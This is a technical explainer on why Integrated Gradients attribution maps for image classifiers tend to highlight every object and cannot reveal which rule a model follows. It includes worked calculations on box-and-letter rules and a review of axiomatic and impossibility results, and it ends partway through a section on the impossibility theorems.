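# Why Integrated Gradients highlights nearly every object in an image, and why its maps fail to show which rule a model used

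## What an attribution map is and how Integrated Gradients computes one

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for working out how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For an image, it gives every pixel a score. Arranged in the shape of the image, these scores form an attribution map, usually viewed as a heatmap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan of Google introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It works on any network that has gradients, without changes to the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes IG as still the most widely used method of its family.

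People use such maps to find out what a model relies on, but IG's maps can fail to show this. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) trained small networks on pictures of letters and boxes, each with a different rule for the right answer. One network was trained to detect whether a certain box was present, and another to distinguish an A from a B and ignore the boxes. The researchers set the training labels according to these rules and verified that the trained networks followed them. The IG maps still highlighted essentially every object, whichever rule the network used.

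A map is diffuse when most objects have sizeable scores, whether or not they matter to the answer. Diffuse maps create an identifiability problem because a reader who has only the maps cannot tell which network follows which rule. Part of the reason is the arithmetic of Integrated Gradients.

### Scores and gradients

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up an image and computes a score for each possible answer. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The classifier gives the answer with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities between 0 and 1, or logits, the raw numbers from which the network computes those probabilities. An attribution map is computed for one score at a time, normally the score of the answer the classifier gave.

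The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter and all others stayed the same. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented maps of these gradients for a given image and class, called saliency maps. The maps bear some relation to where the object is, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes plain gradient maps as visually noisy and as a rough match, at best, for the regions a person would pick out.

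Even without noise, a gradient describes only how the output responds to very small changes in the image, and the output may be flat in that range. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example with two inputs. The output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero for each, although together they produced the whole output. Removing either input alone doesn't reveal its contribution either, because the other input keeps the output at its maximum.

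This flattening is called saturation, and it also happens in large classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the online journal Distill, tracks the output of Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, as a photograph fades in from a starting image. The score for the correct class climbs early and has levelled off by the time the full photograph appears.

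### The formula, step by step

IG deals with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from a starting image to the real one. Write $x$ for the real image, $x'$ for the starting image, $F$ for the chosen output, and $i$ for one of the pixel values. The score of $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at the blended image $(1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x$. The calculation runs as follows.

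1. Choose the starting image, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image for object recognition, because it signifies the absence of objects and because the network's output on it is close to zero. They advise users to check the second point for their own network. Black remains in use: *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), a method for explaining vision models through concepts, takes a uniformly black baseline as well.
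2. Blend the baseline with the real image. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the proportion of the real image in the blend. The series of blends is the path, and in IG it is a straight line. With a black baseline the path is a plain fade-in, in which every object brightens at the same rate. Researchers have since proposed many other paths, but the straight line is still the standard version, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).
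3. Compute the gradient of the output at each blended image.
4. Average these gradients over the path. The integral sign stands for this average.
5. Multiply the average by $x_i - x'_i$, the amount by which the pixel value changed between the baseline and the real image.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced blends:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\times\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_i\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)$$

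Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the result within 5 percent of the exact value. For a translation network, whose output was far from linear, they used 100 to 1,000 steps.

Because of the multiplication in step 5, a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the image scores exactly zero, whatever its gradient. If the image shows white objects on a black background and the baseline is also black, only the objects can be highlighted. Smilkov and colleagues observe that a black ball on a white background never appears in maps multiplied by the image.

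Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. So $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives $x$ an attribution of zero.

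For IG, the blended input is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. The numerical sum approaches that value from below. With five steps, the blended inputs are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.8. With 25 steps it is 0.96, and with 101 steps it is 0.99.

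All the credit in this example comes from the first half of the path, and the gradient at the actual input adds nothing. The 2020 article shows a similar pattern in Inception V4, where the large gradients are concentrated at small values of $\alpha$. An IG map can therefore depend heavily on how the network responds to very dim copies of the photograph.

### Completeness and the zero-score property

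In the one-variable example the score equals the rise in the output. With many pixels, the scores add up to the rise:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. Sarpong and Commey give a short proof that treats the output along the path as a function of $\alpha$ alone. By the chain rule, its rate of change at any point is the sum over all pixels of the gradient times $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 shows that the total change in the output equals the sum of all IG scores.

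If the scores don't add up to the difference between the two outputs, as completeness requires, the sum used too few steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend increasing $m$. But completeness constrains only the total. Sarpong and Commey point out that every path between the same two images yields the same total, while each pixel's share depends on the path. The scores would be complete whether two objects split the credit evenly or one received it all.

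A second guarantee is that a pixel scores zero if the network's output does not depend on it at all. This seems more likely than the first guarantee to keep irrelevant objects dark. Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b), and it follows from the formula because the gradient for such a pixel is zero at every point of the path.

The zero-score property holds, but it does almost nothing to prevent diffuse maps, because it applies only to positions that the output ignores in every possible image. An object's being irrelevant in one picture is not enough. In the pictures of letters and boxes, the objects appear at random places, so a position that holds a meaningless letter in one picture may hold the decisive box in the next. A network that finds the box reliably therefore has to respond to that position. The same is true of photographs, where an object can appear almost anywhere.

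### From scores to a picture

The formula produces three scores per pixel, for red, green and blue, but a heatmap shows only one score per pixel. Most users add the three together, so a positive score for red and an equal negative score for green cancel out.

The sum can still be negative, which means that the pixel lowered the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual signed display, with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones. Many other maps show only the absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures when they plotted gradients for photographs, possibly because the sign depends on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background.

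Taking the absolute value discards information. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from images of the retina, and displayed positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The scores fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the rim and negative inside. They concluded that the network focused on the boundary. A map of absolute values would have shown both the rim and the interior as bright, without the difference in sign.

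The next step is to clip the highest values. A handful of pixels often have far higher values than the rest, and if they set the top of the brightness scale, the map may come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, and the 2020 article does the same.

The cap also makes lower-scoring pixels look brighter. Suppose one pixel of a box scores 10, the box's other hundred pixels score 1 each, and the pixels of a letter score 0.5 each, in a 64-by-64 image with a black background. Without the cap, most of the box appears at a tenth of full brightness and the letter at a twentieth, so both are nearly invisible. With the cap, the box is fully bright and the letter is half as bright. The capped display looks more diffuse, although both displays are faithful to the same scores.

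Finally, the software rescales the values to fit the screen's range, often separately for each map, which makes maps harder to compare. Some users then multiply the result by the original image or lay it on top. Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the two for their object-recognition examples, which adds the photograph's outlines to whatever the scores contain.

### Related methods

The other methods that Kim and colleagues tested also highlighted every object. The simplest method related to IG is gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel value by the gradient at the input image. This is equivalent to IG with a black baseline and a single step. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance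 Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and redistributes it back through the network layer by layer. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which averages the change a feature makes to the output over every order in which the features could be added. DeepSHAP, a faster version for neural networks, builds on DeepLIFT.

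These methods are not fully independent. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs. They also found that DeepLIFT approximated IG well in most of their tests, but poorly in networks that multiply signals together. Agreement among several of these maps is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

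### Rules about one object and rules about several

How much a map would have to convey depends on the model's rule. Kim and colleagues distinguish simple reasoning, in which the answer depends on a single region of the image, from complex reasoning, in which it depends on how several regions combine. In their example, a model that detects baseball bats might rely on the bat alone. It might instead infer a bat from a batter and a glove, without using the bat itself. Or it might rely on the glove when a batter is present and on the bat when there is none.

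For a rule about one object, a good map shows that object bright and the others dark. A map can't fully show a rule that combines objects. For example, the rules "yes only if both boxes are present" and "yes if at least one box is present" both give yes on a picture with two boxes, and both make the two boxes relevant. A map that lit exactly the relevant objects would look the same for either rule, because it has only one number per pixel and can't record how the rule combines the objects. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their 2017 conclusion, writing that they had not addressed "the interactions between the input features or the logic employed by the network".

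## Calculation: how a path from a blank image divides credit among objects

Pictures of letters and boxes are simple enough to work out IG by hand, using one number per object instead of thousands of pixels. Let $b_1$ stand for Box1, the larger of Kim and colleagues' two boxes, $b_2$ for Box2, the smaller one, and $t$ for the letter, which they call Text. Each number is 0 if the object is absent and 1 if it is present, and values in between stand for faint objects. In the baseline, an empty black picture, all three numbers are 0. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the full picture, every object in the picture has the value 0.5.

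A rule then becomes a function $F$ of these numbers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The results below are calculated, not measured, and assume that the network follows the rule exactly on complete pictures and extends it to faint objects as smoothly as the formula does. A trained network may respond quite differently to a half-bright box.

For an object that is present, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula equals 1, so the object's score is the average of its gradient over the path. For an absent object, the factor is 0, so the score is also 0. If the output depends on the picture only through the numbers $x_i$, and each number depends only on the pixels of its own object, then an object's score is the sum of the scores of its pixels.

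### Four rules about two boxes

In a picture with both boxes and no letter, $b_1$ and $b_2$ both equal $\alpha$ at the point $\alpha$ on the path. The table gives the result for four rules.

| Rule | $F$ | Output with both boxes | Gradient for either box at $\alpha$ | Score of each box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only if both are present (AND) | $b_1 b_2$ | 1 | $\alpha$ | 1/2 |
| Yes if at least one is present (OR) | $b_1 + b_2 - b_1 b_2$ | 1 | $1-\alpha$ | 1/2 |
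| The average of the two | $(b_1+b_2)/2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes only if exactly one is present (exclusive-or) | $b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1 b_2$ | 0 | $1-2\alpha$ | 0 |

The gradients along the path depend on the rule. Under AND, brightening one box has no effect at the start of the path, when the other box is still invisible, and its full effect at the end. Under OR, the effect falls from full to zero, because each box adds less as the other becomes visible. Under the average, the effect stays constant. IG keeps only the mean of each gradient along the path, which is 1/2 in all three cases.

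This holds for any rule that treats the two boxes alike, not only for the formulas in the table. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that IG is the only single-path method that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the rise in the output, so each box receives half of the rise when both are present, and a single box receives all of it. A person can therefore work out the object scores from the network's outputs alone, without computing a gradient.

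In the exclusive-or case, both boxes score zero although the network uses both, because each box raises the output during the first half of the path and lowers it by the same amount during the second. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) works through this case with a neural network that represents exclusive-or. IG gives identical attributions when both inputs are off and when both are on, but the paper's own scores for pairs of inputs differ between the two cases.

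The even split under AND depends on the network responding to both boxes in the same way. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) calculates IG for the function $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$. The second term works like an AND, but the effect of $x_2$ grows with its square. IG gives one third of that term to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. If a network required both boxes but its response to Box2 grew in this way, IG would give Box2 twice the score of Box1, even though removing either box would change the answer from yes to no.

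Sundararajan and colleagues give an even more lopsided example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which also behaves like AND when its inputs are 0 or 1. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, IG gives all the credit to the input of 1 because that input is smaller along the whole path. So even when two objects are both relevant, the ratio of their scores is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on each.

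### A rule with a switch

One of the rules that Kim and colleagues planted has a condition in it. If Box2 is present, the answer is yes when Box1 is present too. If Box2 is absent, the letter decides, and the answer is yes for a B. With $t = 1$ for a B, the rule becomes

$$F = b_2 b_1 + (1-b_2)\,t$$

Box2 is a switch that selects either Box1 or Text. In a picture with all three objects, it selects Box1, and the answer is yes. Deleting Text would not change the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore list Box1 and Box2 as the objects a map should highlight here, and Text as one it should avoid.

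At the point $\alpha$ on the path, all three numbers equal $\alpha$, which gives these gradients:

- Box1: the gradient is $b_2 = \alpha$, with an average of 1/2.
- Text: the gradient is $1 - b_2 = 1-\alpha$, with an average of 1/2.
- Box2: the gradient is $b_1 - t = 0$ all the way.

So Box1, which decides the answer, and Text, the irrelevant letter, each score 1/2, while Box2, the switch, scores 0.

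Text receives credit because the switch flips gradually. Halfway along the path, Box2 has the value 0.5, so the formula takes half of its answer from Box1 and half from Text. Box2 shuts Text out completely only at the end. IG averages over the entire path, and Text affects the output for most of it.

Box2 gets zero because its contributions from two terms cancel. The first term, $(1-b_2)t$, equals 0 at both ends of the path and rises to 1/4 in between. IG credits Text with 1/2 for raising this term and gives Box2 $-1/2$ for suppressing Text. The second term, $b_2 b_1$, is an ordinary AND, which gives 1/2 each to Box1 and Box2. The totals therefore show Text's 1/2 but hide the $-1/2$ that offsets it.

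Kim and colleagues also planted the mirrored rule, with Box1 as the switch:

$$F = b_1 b_2 + (1-b_1)\,t$$

Consider a picture with Box1 and Text but no Box2. When Box1 is present, the answer depends on whether Box2 is too, so here the answer is no. Along the path $b_2$ stays at 0, and the output is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which rises to 1/4 and falls back to 0. The gradient for Box1 is $b_2 - t = -\alpha$, which averages $-1/2$, and the gradient for Text is $1-\alpha$, which averages $+1/2$. The negative score for Box1 makes sense, because deleting Box1 would change the answer to yes. Deleting Text would leave the answer at no, yet a map of absolute values shows the two objects as equally bright.

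| Switch | Objects in the picture | Output | Box1 | Box2 | Text | Relevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box2 | Box1, Box2, Text | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Box1, Box2 |
| Box2 | Box1, Box2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Box1, Box2 |
| Box2 | Box1, Text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Text |
| Box1 | Box1, Box2, Text | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Box1, Box2 |
| Box1 | Box1, Text | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Box1 |

IG works well in the second and third rows. When Text is absent, the two boxes share the credit. When the switch is absent, it stays at 0 along the whole path, so Text receives all the credit and the irrelevant Box1 receives none. IG goes wrong when the image contains both the switch and an object that the switch excludes, because the path then passes through images in which that object is only partly excluded.

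The first row also shows how a map can suggest the wrong rule. IG would give the same scores of 1/2 to Box1 and Text for two networks that don't use Box2: one that answers yes only if Box1 and a B are both present, and one that answers yes if either is present.

### When the output rises early

The even split between Box1 and Text depends on the output growing steadily as the picture fades in, but classifiers tend to switch answers more abruptly. We can imitate this by passing $F$ through a steep threshold at $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the new output is close to 0 when $F$ is below $\theta$ and close to 1 when $F$ is above it.

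In the picture with all three objects, $F$ equals $\alpha$ along the path, since $\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)\alpha = \alpha$. The new output therefore jumps at $\alpha = \theta$ and is flat everywhere else. All the credit comes from that one point, and IG divides it in proportion to the gradients there, which are $\theta$ for Box1 and $1-\theta$ for Text. With $\theta = 0.2$, Box1 gets 20 percent of the credit and the irrelevant Text gets 80 percent.

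With $\theta = 0.8$ the shares are reversed. Yet the two networks follow the same rule and give the same output for every combination of fully visible objects. They differ only in how bright a faded picture must be before they output yes. Low thresholds are more troubling because real classifiers often respond early. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in three image classifiers, the score completed 90 percent of its rise, on average, between 28 and 49 percent of the way along the path.

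The division also depends on which object the network recognises first. If we ignore the threshold, the network's response to Box2 might reach full strength at $\alpha = 0.2$, while its responses to Box1 and Text grow evenly to the end. The switch is then fully set for the last four fifths of the path, so Text receives 0.1 and Box1 receives 0.9, which is nearly right. If the network recognised Box2 last, almost all the credit would go to Text. IG can come close to the correct division between Box1 and Text, but whether it does depends on how the network handles faint pictures, which the rule does not determine.

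### The same numbers without a straight path

For the conditional rule without a threshold, the Shapley value gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients without using any half-visible objects. The Shapley value, the quantity from game theory behind SHAP, here averages each object's contribution over the orders in which whole objects can be added. The scores for this rule therefore don't depend on the half-visible objects in the pictures along the straight path.

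Three objects can be added in six orders. Adding Text changes the output from 0 to 1 if Box2 is not yet there, and has no effect otherwise. Text comes before Box2 in three orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Adding Box1 changes the output from 0 to 1 only if Box2 is already there, which also happens in three orders, so its value is also 1/2. Adding Box2 raises the output by 1 when only Box1 is there, lowers it by 1 when only Text is there, and otherwise changes nothing. The increase and the decrease each occur in one order, so they cancel and Box2's value is 0.

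The results agree because the functions for all the box and letter rules above are multilinear, meaning that no variable appears more than once in any product. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that for such functions the Shapley value equals the gradient averaged along the diagonal from all zeros to all ones, which is what IG computes. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the theorem and interprets the values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 can stand for an object that is present with a probability of one half. The score of Text is then the average effect of adding it to random collections of objects drawn this way.

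*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extends the result to any sum of a multilinear function and single-variable functions, with any start and end points. It also proves that, for multilinear functions, every path is equivalent to a weighted mixture of orders in which to add the inputs. For the conditional rule, Text's score is therefore the total weight of the orders that add Text before Box2. Bending the path can reduce that weight, but it reaches zero only if the path always adds Box2 before Text, and choosing such a path requires knowing the rule that the map was supposed to reveal.

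Sun and Sundararajan also proved that the two methods agree at all starting and end points only for functions of this kind. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, found other functions for which the methods agree on paths from all zeros to all ones, such as a product in which every input passes through the same curve. An AND rule therefore still gives each box half the credit if the network responds to both boxes along the same curve, whatever its shape.

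With the steep threshold, IG and the Shapley value give Text different scores. The Shapley value uses only pictures in which each object is either complete or absent. The threshold doesn't change the model's answer on those pictures, so the Shapley value still gives Text 1/2 when $\theta = 0.2$, while IG gives it 0.8. In this example, the straight path accounts for 0.3 of Text's 0.8. The other 0.5 arises because both methods start from an empty picture and credit Text for its effect on pictures in which Box2 is not yet fully present.

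The scores also depend on the starting point. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, calculated Shapley values for the same switch rule, but averaged over both possible values of each missing input instead of setting it to zero. The selected input then scores 0.375, three times the unselected input's 0.125, and the switch still scores 0. IG gives the same three scores if the path starts with every object at half strength. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that different ways of applying the Shapley value to a model give very different results, so the theorem that only one such value satisfies its axioms does not establish which scores are right.

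### Why the scores land on objects

In Kim and colleagues' pictures, a black baseline confines the scores to the objects, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero on the black background. The two boxes measure 10 by 10 and 4 by 4 pixels, so they cover at most 116 of the 4,096 pixels in a picture, or less than 3 percent. Scores scattered at random over the whole picture would give the boxes about that share of the total. In a picture of the two boxes alone, IG gives them 100 percent of the total, whatever the network has learned.

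A map with bright objects on a dark background is therefore no evidence that the network uses those objects. Completeness adds to the effect because the whole rise in the output must be divided among the few pixels whose factor is not zero.

For the same reason, IG cannot give credit to a missing object. In the mirrored example, the answer is no because Box2 is missing, and adding Box2 would change the answer to yes. But the place where Box2 could have been is black in both the image and the baseline, so it scores zero. The map can highlight only the objects that are present, including the irrelevant letter.

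An object's brightness on a heatmap depends on its size as well as its score. Suppose both boxes are filled in, each scores 1/2, and each score spreads evenly over the box's pixels. Each pixel of the large box then scores 0.005 and each pixel of the small box about 0.031, so the small box looks about six times as bright. An object with a total score of zero can also show up, since its positive and negative pixel scores can cancel in the sum but remain visible in a map of absolute values. This may be one reason the maps from Kim and colleagues' trained networks highlighted nearly every object, although the calculation gives the switch a score of zero.

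### What a score on an irrelevant object does show

The IG score on Text is an average of gradients along the path, so a nonzero score proves that the network responds to Text somewhere between the blank image and the real one. But an object the network uses can still score zero, as Box2 does under the conditional rule and both boxes do under exclusive-or.

An input can score zero for several reasons because it can be irrelevant in several senses. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three for a prediction function in *Null importance*. An input is globally irrelevant if the output never depends on it. It is locally irrelevant if the output does not depend on it near the example being explained. It is irrelevant at a point if the output's gradient with respect to it is zero there.

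In the conditional rule with all three objects present, the gradient for Text at the real picture is $1 - b_2 = 0$, so Text is irrelevant at that point. With the steep threshold, Text is also locally irrelevant, because the output is flat around the picture. But Text is not globally irrelevant, because the letter determines the output whenever Box2 is absent. The zero-score property covers only global irrelevance, but someone who asks why the network's output was yes for this picture usually means one of the other two kinds.

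Gradient times input, the simpler method that uses the gradient only at the real picture, gets this case right when there is no threshold. It gives 1 to Box1 and 0 to both Box2 and Text, which matches the effect of deleting each object by itself. With the threshold, it gives 0 to all three because the output has saturated. IG avoids that failure by including gradients from faded versions of the picture, so it also includes the network's response to Text in those versions.

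### Does IG simply answer a different question?

One possible defense of these scores is that they describe the path, while critics judge them by a different standard. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The blank image represents the absence of the cause. Their method grew out of *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), which treats dimmed copies of an image as alternatives to the real one and adds up the gradients over them. Sun and Sundararajan describe a path score as the sum of infinitely many infinitesimal changes, each made to one input while the rest stay fixed. *IG2* (2024) also presents IG as a way to identify which features cause the output for the real image rather than the output for the baseline.

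Seen this way, the score of 1/2 for Text is correct, because Text pushes the output up as the picture fades in, until Box2 blocks its effect. Sarpong and Commey state that an attribution has meaning only relative to its reference and its path. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the output would change if someone altered the input from outside. On this view, the objection that deleting Text changes nothing judges the score by a causal standard that IG isn't meant to meet.

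The conditional rule can test this defence, because there are several reasonable definitions of what matters in the picture with all three objects. If an object matters when deleting it alone changes the answer, only Box1 matters, because without Box2 the letter determines the answer, which is still yes. If an object matters when the rule uses it, as in Kim and colleagues' list, Box1 and Box2 both matter.

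Huang and Marques-Silva use a broader definition. They count an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs that guarantees the answer whatever the other inputs are and contains nothing superfluous. Here Box1 and Box2 form one such set. Box1 and Text form another, because with both present the answer is yes whichever way the switch is set. All three objects are therefore relevant, so by this definition IG is right to give Text a positive score but wrong to give Box2 zero. IG gives positive scores only to Box1 and Text, and none of the three definitions makes exactly those two objects relevant.

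The scores thus describe how the output rose from its value at the blank image, and they explain even that only partly. The output that Text contributed through its own branch was gone by the end of the path. IG counted this loss as a negative contribution from Box2, and a positive contribution of the same size cancelled it in Box2's total. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell that this happened.

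In the threshold example, the output rises mainly because of Text when $\theta = 0.2$ and mainly because of Box1 when $\theta = 0.8$. Both sets of scores accurately describe the fade-in. But the two networks follow the same rule and give the same answers on all complete pictures, so the difference between their maps cannot reflect a difference in rules. If we accept the defence, an IG map describes a network's behaviour on a series of dimmed pictures, and a reader needs further evidence to infer the rule.

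## Proofs about what attributions can reveal

Since the path and the network's response to faint objects affect how IG divides credit, its users need a reason to accept that division. Experiments had not given Sundararajan and colleagues one. In every test they could think of, a bad result might come from the unnatural images used in the test, from a misbehaving model or from a misbehaving attribution method. They therefore wrote down properties, called axioms, that any attribution method ought to have, and asked which methods have them all. Completeness and the zero-score property are two of these axioms. The others are:

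- Sensitivity(a): if the image differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the output differs too, that feature's score is not zero. Plain gradients break this axiom because of saturation.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output on every possible input get the same scores, however their insides differ. DeepLIFT and LRP break this one.
- Linearity: if a model's output is a weighted sum of two networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
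- Symmetry: two inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores if they have equal values in the image and in the baseline.

### The uniqueness results

The 2017 argument for IG has two steps. First, only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the image, satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the zero-score property. Sundararajan and colleagues took this from a theorem Eric Friedman published in 2004 about dividing a project's cost among its participants. Second, the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

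Both steps have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall when a participant demands more, and that no participant's share is negative. But a neural network's output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without Friedman's assumptions, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the four axioms.

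Such methods can give absurd scores. One example is the rule "yes only if both boxes are present" with a path that adds Box1, adds Box2, removes Box1, removes Box2, and then adds Box1 and Box2 again. Each time the path adds Box1, Box2 is absent and the output stays at 0. When it removes Box1, Box2 is present and the output drops by 1, so Box1 scores −1. Box2 scores 2, since each of its two additions raises the output by 1 and its removal changes nothing. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, but Box1's score is negative even though both boxes are equally necessary.

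Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards their values in the image. The methods that remain are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. IG is one of these methods, but so is the Shapley value, because adding the inputs one at a time also follows a path without reversals.

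Sundararajan and colleagues had already conceded that the Shapley value also satisfies their axioms if averages over several paths are allowed. In their $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, IG gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They called it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They objected more strongly on practical grounds, because the Shapley value takes far more computation and relies on mixtures of image and baseline that may not resemble anything in the training data.

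The theorem about symmetry also fails as stated. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), by Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas, describes other paths that preserve symmetry. These paths are straight whenever preserving symmetry requires it and curved in other cases. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) strengthens the case that IG is unique. One of its theorems shows that, among methods that use a single path without reversals, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires that the scores stay the same if, for example, a temperature input changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

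They also prove that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the zero-score property and symmetric monotonicity, at least for smooth functions. Suppose the output responds at least as strongly to one input as to another everywhere between the baseline and the image. Symmetric monotonicity then requires the first input's score, divided by the amount that input changed, to be at least as large as the second's.

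A third theorem relies on proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more obvious sense for investors who share a return than for machine learning. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best, and treat the special axioms as signs of where IG is suitable.

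Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, defends IG as a measure of how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in a later layer. A hidden layer has no natural set of axes, so the post requires attributions to behave sensibly when the layer's coordinates are rotated. If one new axis points exactly along the layer's activity, that axis should get all the credit. The post sketches a proof that only IG's straight-line path meets this requirement. The proof starts from the 2017 version of the path theorem, so it needs the same repair.

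The argument has less force for images because pixels provide natural axes, so a map doesn't need to stay valid when two pixels are replaced with mixtures of both. If a single axis represents the whole picture, giving it all the credit doesn't show how to divide that credit among objects. In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that completeness is worth having, and another participant replied that scores without some such bound are hardly attributions.

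### What the axioms leave out

A uniqueness theorem shows that IG is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. None of those axioms requires the maps to be informative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are. Implementation invariance ensures that networks computing the same function get the same map, but no axiom ensures that the maps differ when the functions do.

Linearity even makes some of these coincidences unavoidable. In the notation used for the boxes, subtracting the AND rule from the OR rule leaves

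$$(b_1 + b_2 - b_1 b_2) - b_1 b_2 = b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1 b_2$$

which is exclusive-or. In the picture with both boxes, IG gives exclusive-or a score of zero for each box. By linearity, the maps for AND and OR must then be identical.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness is incompatible with a stricter zero-score axiom that could keep irrelevant objects dark. Under this axiom, an input scores zero if the output doesn't depend on it anywhere near the image. The paper's example is a model that outputs 1 if its first input is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and ignores its second input. If the first input is well below zero in the baseline and well above zero in the real input, the output is flat around the real input, so the axiom requires both scores to be zero. But completeness requires them to add up to 1. The same conflict arises for any classifier whose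 output is flat around a photograph, because every object in it is locally irrelevant but a complete method still has to distribute the whole rise in the output.

### Reading a map as a test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024, first posted in 2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied mathematically what an attribution map can reveal. In their setup, a user tries to decide from the scores alone whether a hypothesis about a model is true. The hypotheses concern how the output changes when one feature varies near the input. For instance, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise the model's score. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature wants to know whether changing that feature affects the output at all.

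A test is any procedure, possibly random, that uses the scores to accept or reject the hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when it is false. Both are worst-case values over all the models the user considers possible. A perfect test has 1 for both. A test that ignores the scores and rejects with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$.

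For every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

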